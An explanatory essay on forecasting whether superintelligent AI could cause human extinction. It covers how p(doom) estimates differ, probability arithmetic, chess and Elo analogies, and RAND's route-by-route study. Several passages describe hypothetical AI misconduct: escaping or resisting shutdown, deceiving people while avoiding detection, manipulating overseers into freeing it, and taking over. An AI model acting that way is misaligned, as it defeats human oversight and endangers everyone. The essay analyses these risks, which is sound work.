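# Forecasting whether superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and why expert views are hard to elicit

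## What is being forecast, and what a probability of extinction means

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of the people doing this work think it could cause human extinction, the death of every human being. They often state this worry as a probability, informally called p(doom). Published estimates range from zero to 99.9%. There are no comparable past events from which to calculate a rate, and people who give estimates often have different events in mind.

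Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and he added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

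To interpret such a number, a reader needs to know which outcome it covers, by when, under what conditions and on what evidence. Hubinger's sentence specifies the outcome (all humans dead) and the date (about September 2036), but it gives only a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both fit. The condition appears in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, which reported that he rated the risk from existing models "low" and worried about later systems that could improve themselves. As for the evidence, GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI would wipe people out. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) correctly described the number as one man's estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

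Within days, two articles got even the plain parts wrong. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite mistake and attributed Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to Coxon, who had named an earlier date and given no probability.

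### Extinction and its neighbors

Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, joined the exchange and wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted his sentence only up to the parenthesis. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad.

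An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual example besides extinction is disempowerment, in which humans suffer a severe and permanent loss of control over the future but may survive. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count disempowerment among existential risks, along with extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

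Forecasting studies often ask about a different outcome, a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years (over 800 million people today). Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" more loosely, for harms that *affect* roughly a tenth of the world and still allow recovery, so mass unemployment could count under their wording even if nobody died.

Under these definitions, every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so a consistent person can't think extinction is the more likely of the two. Global catastrophe overlaps with both categories, but neither contains it nor falls entirely within it. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An AI takeover that killed no one would count only as an existential catastrophe. If births dwindled until the last people died of old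 age, humanity would go extinct without a global catastrophe, because no single event would have killed a tenth of the people alive within five years.

Writers define these terms differently. Grey and Segerie use "doom" to cover extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization, while Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction alone. "X-risk" normally abbreviates "existential risk", but Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it only for extinction by AI. This is fine because he tells the reader, but it means that estimates of "x-risk" in his sense cannot be compared directly with other writers' estimates.

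One person can give very different probabilities to different bad outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of "powerful AI" (powerful enough to make human labor obsolete), and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same ten years. Grey and Segerie's list of p(doom) figures includes only the 46%. None of the three is a probability of extinction, and the ten years begin when somebody builds the AI, whenever that is. His takeover estimate also varied with the conditions. He gave 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans had built, and about 50% to a takeover if nobody made any effort to prevent one.

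Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly concludes that a large fraction of people would die if misaligned AI systems took over, but that literal extinction "seems unlikely". It adds that, on typical worldviews, moderate disagreement on this point probably shouldn't change what anyone does. That may well be right for someone choosing what to work on, but the distinction still matters when comparing forecasts, because the same person's probabilities of takeover and extinction can differ severalfold.

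### Public figures that answer different questions

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" and Dario Amodei's 25% in three sentences. The figures look like estimates of the same probability.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given similar probabilities for different events. In a 2025 CBS interview, he put the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans at 10 to 20%, according to the technology site TechSpot. That July, an interviewer suggested to him a 20% risk of something catastrophic within 20 years. Hinton answered, "More or less, yes," but called all such numbers "just gut feelings", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The two then clarified, as most interviews do not, that they meant a 20% chance of losing everyone rather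 than a certainty of losing 20% of people. The expected number of deaths is about 1.6 billion either way, but in the second case more than six billion people would survive. By September 2026 Hinton was discussing extinction, and he told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a vaguer question. Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He named neither a date nor an outcome. His two figures leave no room for a mediocre future, so they seem more like a rough split than a worked-out forecast.

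Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more in a video testimonial, according to the Reuters story *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* in The Jerusalem Post. The story includes no deadline for his estimate. Hubinger gave the same number for the same event, but without a deadline for Nanda's estimate, we can't tell whether the two men agree.

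Loose wording explains only part of the disagreement. In Grey and Segerie's collection, the investor Marc Andreessen gives 0%, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun below 0.01%, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin 10%, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio 20%, Holden Karnofsky 50%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80%, Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.9%. Grey and Segerie warn that many of these people give no timeframe and mean different things by "doom", but agreeing on a date and definition seems unlikely to reconcile LeCun's estimate with Yampolskiy's. Among the many well-known estimates between 10% and 25%, differences in wording could account for most of the gap or hide a much larger one.

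### Ten percent in a decade, ten percent in a century

Dates are the easiest part to check with arithmetic. Let r be the chance of extinction in one decade, given that people are alive at its start. If r never changes, the chance of surviving n decades is (1 − r)^n, and the chance of extinction somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

At 10% per decade over 75 years, roughly the rest of this century, n is 7.5 and the total probability is 1 − 0.9^7.5, or about 55%. On the same assumption, someone who says "10% this century" is claiming about 1.4% per decade, a seventh of what someone who says "10% in a decade" is claiming.

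The formula changes how some of the public figures compare. Hinton's 20% in 20 years comes to 10.6% per decade, which is about the same as Hubinger's lower bound, although it sounds twice as alarming. Shendruk's error matters more than it seems to, because a 10% chance by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, is equivalent to about 22% per decade.

All of this assumes a constant rate, which is a strong assumption. It works for radioactive atoms, whose chance of decaying does not change with age. But the danger from AI depends on what people have built, how they control it and what they have learned, all of which change. If the rate varies over time as h(t), the chance of extinction by time T is 1 − exp(−∫h(t)dt), with the integral running from now to T. A ten-year forecast determines only the first ten years of that integral. The table shows four hypothetical risk paths, each with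 a 10% chance of extinction in the first decade.

| How the risk develops | First decade | 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous transition, then safety | 10% | 10% |
| Even odds between no risk at all and 20% in every decade | 10% | 41% |
| Constant | 10% | 55% |
| Five percentage points higher each decade | 10% | 91% |

The top row is close to what many people mean by "getting through" the arrival of superintelligence. Whether the first such systems are under control settles the matter early. In the row below it, only the forecaster's knowledge changes, not the world. Someone who cannot tell whether the danger is real should find a safe decade mildly reassuring, and in this example the risk for the following decade drops to 8.9%. A rising path fits a world in which people keep building stronger systems without learning to control them. The table omits a path in which superintelligence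 arrives only in the 2050s and the first decade carries almost no risk. The formula is useful for showing that two claims differ, but asking the forecaster again is better than using it to convert a forecast to a new date.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". This is correct in one respect, since the percentage isn't based on counts of past cases. A forecast of a 10% chance of rain is based on a long record of similar days, but there is no record of similar planets where superintelligent AI was built.

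But probability has another meaning, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey developed in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". In this sense, a probability is the strength of one person's belief, as revealed by the bets that person would accept. Believing something at 10% means finding it as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Although these probabilities are subjective, they must be consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 must give at least 10% for extinction by 2050, and 90% or less for survival to 2036. Consistency is a weak test, since a wild belief can pass it. People also disagree about whether such probabilities should guide policy.

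Odds express a probability p as the ratio p to (1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds show differences between extreme probabilities more clearly than percentages do. Yudkowsky's 95% is 19 to 1 and Yampolskiy's 99.9% is 999 to 1, about a fiftyfold difference, though the percentages are only about five points apart. Odds also make it simple to update on evidence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a laboratory result is four times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. A person at 1 to 9 moves to 4 to 9, or 31%, while a person at LeCun's 0.01% moves to 0.04%. Both have updated correctly on the same result, but the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 31.

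The standard test of whether one person's beliefs are better than another's is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely, about one in ten happens. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single case, and extinction offers at most one.

Extinction forecasts are also hard to score. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry, which is to specify a measurable outcome, set a deadline and wait. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so every recorded score will favor whoever gave the lowest probability. Survival is weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose an observer equally trusts two forecasters, one who gives a 10% chance of extinction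 by 2036 and one who gives 1%. If humanity survives to 2036, the observer's trust in the first should fall only from 50% to just under 48%.

Bets have the same problem, since someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win. One workaround is for the doubter to pay the believer now, and for the believer to return a larger sum if people are still alive at the deadline. But this looks just like a loan. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years adds only about one percentage point to the annual interest rate that would make the deal fair, and the rates people would accept because they want cash now vary by far more than that.

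Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score than forecasts of extinction. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes various numbers of deaths, from a thousand up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Those forecasts specify an outcome and a date, and people will be alive to check the ones about smaller losses, but none of them gives a probability of extinction.

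### Deep uncertainty

Axios observed during the September uproar that, inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Economists have argued for a century about whether a number can express such uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where probabilities come from symmetry, as with dice, or from counting, as with an insurer's records of fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that there are no similar cases to count. He thought most important business decisions were of that kind.

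Policy analysts later extended the idea from a single decision-maker to a group. The RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities apply or how to value the results. Later work in the same tradition added disagreement over which outcomes to consider. Extinction from AI is deeply uncertain in this sense, because informed people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes.

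Ramsey's successors reply to Knight that people who must act will act as if they held some probability, so they may as well state it. That seems right as far as it goes, and Hinton's behavior supports it. He gives a figure and then says, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But a bare figure doesn't show how firmly the person holds it. An insurer's 10% may rest on thousands of past claims, so one more will hardly change it. A researcher's 10% for extinction might become 3% or 40% after one good argument. Christiano was unusually open about this in 2023. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, a fourfold change in the odds without new evidence.

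## Describing the harm when its method cannot be predicted

The day after Coxon resigned, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The answers Scribner gathered were general. People might use a very capable AI to make weapons, or they might lose control of one that copies itself, attacks infrastructure and resists attempts to shut it down. Hubinger had offered no method either. It is usually fair to complain that a forecaster who puts 10% on an event but can't say how it would happen hasn't thought it through. An engineer who gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing, for example, should be able to identify the part that would fail. But there is a respectable argument that a forecaster facing an opponent that plans better than they do should expect to get its plan wrong.

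### The winner is easier to predict than the moves

The idea that machines might exterminate people came before any detailed account of how they would do it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion", leading to either utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, and predicted that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He also forecast that this would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's page of his quotations.

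Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, met the same difficulty in his fiction. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, he once tried to write a story about a being of more than human intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He included the physical extinction of the human race among the possibilities, again without describing how it would happen.

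Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded from Vinge's observation that we can sometimes predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions without being able to predict the actions. This is narrower and more useful than taking the opaque wall literally, since a wall that hid the outcome too would leave nobody with grounds for forecasting extinction over utopia. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a weaker player must fail to predict some of its moves, but can still be confident that it will win. As a program gets stronger, we become surer of the result and less sure of the next move, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*.

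Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you confidently expect to arrive. For that, you have to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city. You don't need to know the streets, or even where the trip starts.

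Readers of that essay objected that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers and no intelligence is guiding it. A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows how the two cases differ. You write down a probability for each legal move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On every turn, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

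Good probabilities for each bounce would be enough to work out where a pinball ends up. To predict how a chess game ends, you also need to know what the player is trying to do and how good they are at it, because no one can trace every line of play to the end.

Another reader compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C, which keeps the room at that temperature although nobody can say when the heating will come on. That comparison seems right to me. The result is predictable because the system keeps taking whatever action produces it.

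The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Every 400 points of difference in Elo rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The formula contains no information about openings, tactics or style, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could use it to bet sensibly on a tournament.

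The chess analogy also gives a reason for caution, because an AI that is "smarter than us" could be anything from a slight favorite to a near-certain winner, depending on the size of the gap. Deep Blue won its famous match by 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess. That is a score of 58%, about what an advantage of 58 Elo points would produce. In 1978 the International Master David Levy had beaten the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, which corresponds to an advantage of about 190 points for the human.

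Uncertainty about the rating gap also lowers the forecast. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be 800 points stronger than you or exactly your equal. The average advantage is 400 points, but the opponent's expected score is the average of 99% and 50%, or about 75%, rather than the 91% the table gives for a 400-point gap. Elo ratings also depend on the results of past games, and humanity has never played a superintelligence, so neither side has a rating. Chess shows that a person can predict who will win without predicting how, but it can't provide the probability that a superintelligence would defeat humanity.

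### What the comparison takes for granted

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky applied the chess argument to the real world in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they use Stockfish, a program far stronger than Deep Blue, as their example. They write that the smarter AIs are, the easier it is to predict that the AIs will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward."

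For the outcome to be human extinction, the AI must have goals that conflict with our survival, its advantage over us must be large, and real-world conditions must allow that advantage to be decisive. These conditions need no separate argument in chess, where the rules set the players against each other, ratings measure the gap in skill, and only play on the board affects the result.

The chess analogy is least helpful for predicting a superintelligence's goals. If a superintelligence aimed at human welfare, the same reasoning would predict that people will do very well, by means they couldn't have foreseen. Good understood this. In his 1959 paper, he called it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings," and in his 1965 paper, he made the benefits conditional on a machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

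Soares and Yudkowsky argue that one need not know the AI's particular goal, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy and material. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, they say a hastily built AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources "in pursuit of some end" and wipe out humanity in the process. The general idea is called instrumental convergence. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that the machine moves energy efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the energy for.

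That reasoning suggests that an AI with an unknown goal would seek resources, but not that it would have no concern at all for the people in the way. That depends on how training shapes the system's motives, which an argument about chess can't settle. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, argues that the book's chapter on this point presents "effectively zero empirical research" showing that current training methods produce fundamentally alien motives.

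In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for work on black holes, disputes the size of AI's advantage over humans. He too asks "how?", but he means how an AI would become so much smarter than us, rather than how it would kill us. He grants that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery, such as AlphaEvolve, which has improved algorithms used to train its underlying language model. But he argues that none comes close to sustaining its own improvement without people. He compares the problem to making life in the laboratory, where seventy years of work have produced many components of a cell but no cell built from simple chemicals. He says that those who predict an intelligence explosion must explain how optimization could generate new conceptual frameworks at an ever-accelerating pace.

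I think Klainerman is entitled to ask. Someone who tells me Stockfish will beat me doesn't have to predict its moves, but should give me a reason to believe it is strong. His biological comparison helps him less than it seems to, though, because life did begin, even if nobody can yet say how. He asks what the "loss function" (the quantity a system learns to minimize) would be for discovering calculus, but natural selection had none either, and it produced people who discovered calculus. He wrote a few weeks after OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and he replies to such results that the machines used questions and concepts that already existed. That may explain what mathematicians will still be needed for, but it is less clear that winning a struggle over power stations and governments would require inventing a new branch of mathematics.

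AI might also gain a large advantage without an intelligence explosion. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity because they could quickly come to rival it in numbers and resources.

Karnofsky's argument also answers an objection that chess players tend to raise early, which is that a large enough handicap can outweigh skill. An ordinary club player will beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen and both rooks. Humans own the factories, the armies and the off switches, while a new AI owns nothing, so perhaps its skill won't matter. That depends on how big the handicap is and how long it lasts. A chess player rarely regains a lost queen, but people may reduce an AI's handicap themselves by giving AI systems money, computers and authority because the systems are useful. Vinge replied to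 the objection with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times slower than you. A year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time, and he had little doubt that you would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This assumes that the masters keep asking for advice and acting on it. The handicap is a serious objection to a forecast about the first day of superintelligence, but a weaker objection to one about its tenth year.

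Physics also limits what a superintelligence could do. The research group AI Impacts calculated in *You can't predict a game of pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every collision. Twelve bounces multiply it by roughly 240 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of the disks the ball bounces off. No intelligence could plan a shot that far ahead, and a superintelligence would face the same kind of limit in any task that depends on predicting chaotic motion.

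Chaos rules out long, precise schemes carried out blind, but it does much less to stop an agent that can observe and adjust, as a good pinball player does with the flippers. Slow processes, such as running experiments and building factories, may be a bigger obstacle. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the supplement to a chapter titled "We'd Lose", lists among the questions answered in the book whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop. Delay matters to a forecaster even if it doesn't change the eventual outcome, because it moves probability from "by 2036" to some later date.

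Finally, the real world doesn't have a known set of rules as chess does. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody can be sure of such limits for a superintelligence acting in the world. A general in 1900 listing the ways to destroy a city would have left out nuclear fission, which was discovered in 1938. The lack of known rules seems to favor whichever side is better at finding new moves. It also makes a crushing result less certain than in chess, because the contest might involve many governments and several rival AIs, and nobody has measured how far skill at known tasks carries over to it. I would not apply the table's 99% to such a contest, even for a very large gap in intelligence.

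### Going through the routes one by one

The opposite approach is to name ways in which everyone could die and check each one. RAND, a research institute, did this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analyzed how an AI might exploit three known threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) instead described the work as wargames and simulations.

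They began with the refutable hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilization with survivors as extinction.

Nuclear war appeared the least likely method to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few weapons to irradiate all the world's farmland. According to the report, the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by this method.

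The researchers could not rule out human extinction from an engineered pandemic, but they could not determine whether it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought lethality close to 100% was probably achievable. The main obstacle was that isolated communities would cut themselves off, so to cause extinction an AI would have to keep acting after society had broken down.

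Their third threat was deliberate overheating of the planet. If an AI accelerated ordinary climate change, some places would remain habitable, but enough gas with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and describes the AI's role in causing it as unclear.

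The team concluded that for any of the three routes, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The study found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

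The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that campaigns on these dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that Vermeer's team had given no reason why a superintelligence should confine itself to three known routes, and had in effect tried to guess the plans of something much smarter than themselves. This is the chess argument again, and it is a good objection to reading the study as a general reassurance, because the apparent difficulty of three routes is little evidence about routes nobody has thought of. One reader of the reply objected that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious response to RAND was a counterexample, which the Observatory had not supplied.

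The reply's better point is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. RAND's calculations about survivors in remote places assume that the survivors are still free to hide. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. But nearly all of the nine million were still alive after the surrender. For extinction to follow a takeover, the AI must also aim to kill people or pursue a goal incompatible with their survival.

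RAND's list includes an objective to cause extinction, but Soares and Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't need one. People die because the AI uses the planet for something else, much as builders destroy an anthill without intending to harm the ants. The RAND researchers concluded that, for the three routes they examined, an actor would have to seek extinction deliberately. A study of what happens to people when machines rapidly expand industry for their own purposes would test Soares and Yudkowsky's claim more directly.

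### Stories, lists and the space between them

People who want to be believed usually tell a story. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows an imaginary AI called Sable from its training to human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky offer this story as an illustration, and hold that nobody can predict the actual course of events. A reader can picture Sable and check whether each thing it does is possible.

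The cost is that every detail makes the story less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If extinction by AI has a 10% chance, and one in five of those extinctions would involve a pandemic, then extinction by AI through a pandemic has a 2% chance. The chance that the pandemic also starts in a particular country is smaller still. Yet people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The invasion supplied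 a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

Lists produce the opposite error. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When they left out major branches, people moved far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems". Someone who reads RAND's three routes may similarly forget to allow for a fourth. So a forecaster should suspect that an estimate is too high after reading a vivid scenario and too low after reading a list of difficult routes.

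It helps to write down how much of the estimate rests on routes nobody has named. Suppose two people each give 10% to extinction by AI. One puts 1% on each of three named routes and 7% on everything else. The other puts 9% on one of those three routes and 1% on everything else. If a study then shows that the route they share is impossible, the first person should drop to about 9% and the second to about 1%. Both would be reasoning correctly, and arguing about the study would waste their time, because they disagree about the probability of the unnamed routes.

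*Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly objects that doomsday scenarios rest on many assumptions, for example that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes control, that it is centralized and that it decides to destroy humanity. Some of these are details that can be dropped without weakening the general claim. Centralization is one, since Karnofsky's version involves a large population of AIs. Others are premises. Every version in which the AI acts against everyone's wishes requires it to escape human control, so doubts about that escape lower the probability of all such versions. A claim that leaves out the method still depends on its premises, and it can look more probable than it is because they go unstated. The next section discusses the problems with multiplying the probabilities of such premises together.

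### What the claim must still predict

Mechanize criticizes Soares and Yudkowsky's book as untestable. Its essay argues that their theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. Critics had made a similar objection to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one of Bostrom's defenders conceded that his book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true, but added that almost every book on almost any subject has this weakness.

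Read literally, the book's title could be tested by building a superintelligence and seeing whether people are still alive some years later, but the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it. The writers also say the title does not express complete certainty, so human survival would be evidence against their view without disproving it. Mechanize asks for some evidence from existing systems to support the theory behind the prediction, which seems reasonable. That evidence would concern the theory's premises, so nobody would need to know an AI's future moves to provide it.

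Yudkowsky accepted a version of this standard in *Belief in Intelligence*. He admitted that he would predict exactly the same moves from Kasparov as from a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", but said his belief in Kasparov's superiority still led him to predict that the final position would be a win for Kasparov. Although a vast number of positions fit that prediction, a vast number are ruled out, and a few defeats would count against the belief. A forecast of extinction that names an outcome and a date meets the same minimum standard, but because nobody can wait for the result, it also needs predictions that can be checked earlier.

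RandomBlue suggests a way to test whether an AI's advantage is real. If it is, the AI's surprising actions should mostly serve its goals better than the actions experts expected. If they are mostly blunders, the AI is less capable than its proponents think. Engineers can run this test on existing systems if they record their expectations beforehand.

Other predictions are about whether skill decides outcomes in messy real-world situations. If it does, AI systems should overcome larger handicaps as they improve, against opponents with more money, more staff and the right to change the rules. If more capable systems stopped getting better results outside games and exams, that would support people who expect bottlenecks to keep limiting AI.

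RAND's requirements are also useful here because all but one, the wish to cause extinction, apply to most routes, including ones nobody has named. They overlap with Scribner's list of what AI would have to get much better at, which includes long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A forecaster can say in advance how far each of these abilities should have advanced by a given year, and that forecast can later be proved wrong.

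Predictions about goals are the hardest to test, since a capable system with bad intentions might behave well until it no longer had to. Soares and Yudkowsky could therefore argue that good behavior in today's models is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but then bad behavior must be weak evidence too. A person's estimate before a test must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If someone puts the risk at 10%, thinks a good and a bad result equally likely, and would go up to 16% after a bad one, they must go down to 4% after a good one.

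## Estimating the risk from past cases or from a chain of steps

A forecaster who can't predict how a superintelligence would kill everyone can still try to estimate how likely that is without polling anyone. One way is to find past events that resemble the arrival of superintelligence and count how many ended in disaster. Another is to split the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Both methods still require judgment, either to decide which past events are similar enough to count or to estimate the probability of each step.

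### Counting similar cases

Counting past impacts works well for estimating the risk from asteroids. The Moon has no weather to wear away its craters, so they preserve a long record of impacts in Earth's neighborhood. The French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used that record to calculate that the chance of an extinction-sized impact in the next century is about 1 in 300 million, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023). Forecasters use the term "reference class" for a set of past cases like this that are similar enough to supply a rate.

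Even for asteroids, past craters give only part of the risk, because they don't show whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Plenty of data doesn't help much either if it stops far short of extinction. Researchers have compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a regular curve. When titotal extended the curve to the whole human population, it gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. But the trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. A very slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

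The data on AI are even thinner, and they concern today's systems rather than a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that estimates from past cases are unreliable because no reference class exists. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) instead tries several imperfect reference classes to see what range they give for superhuman AI. The table shows the averages over a fifty-year period.

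| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Species facing a more capable newcomer | Species that died out | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Incidents extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated human extinctions | 0.005% |

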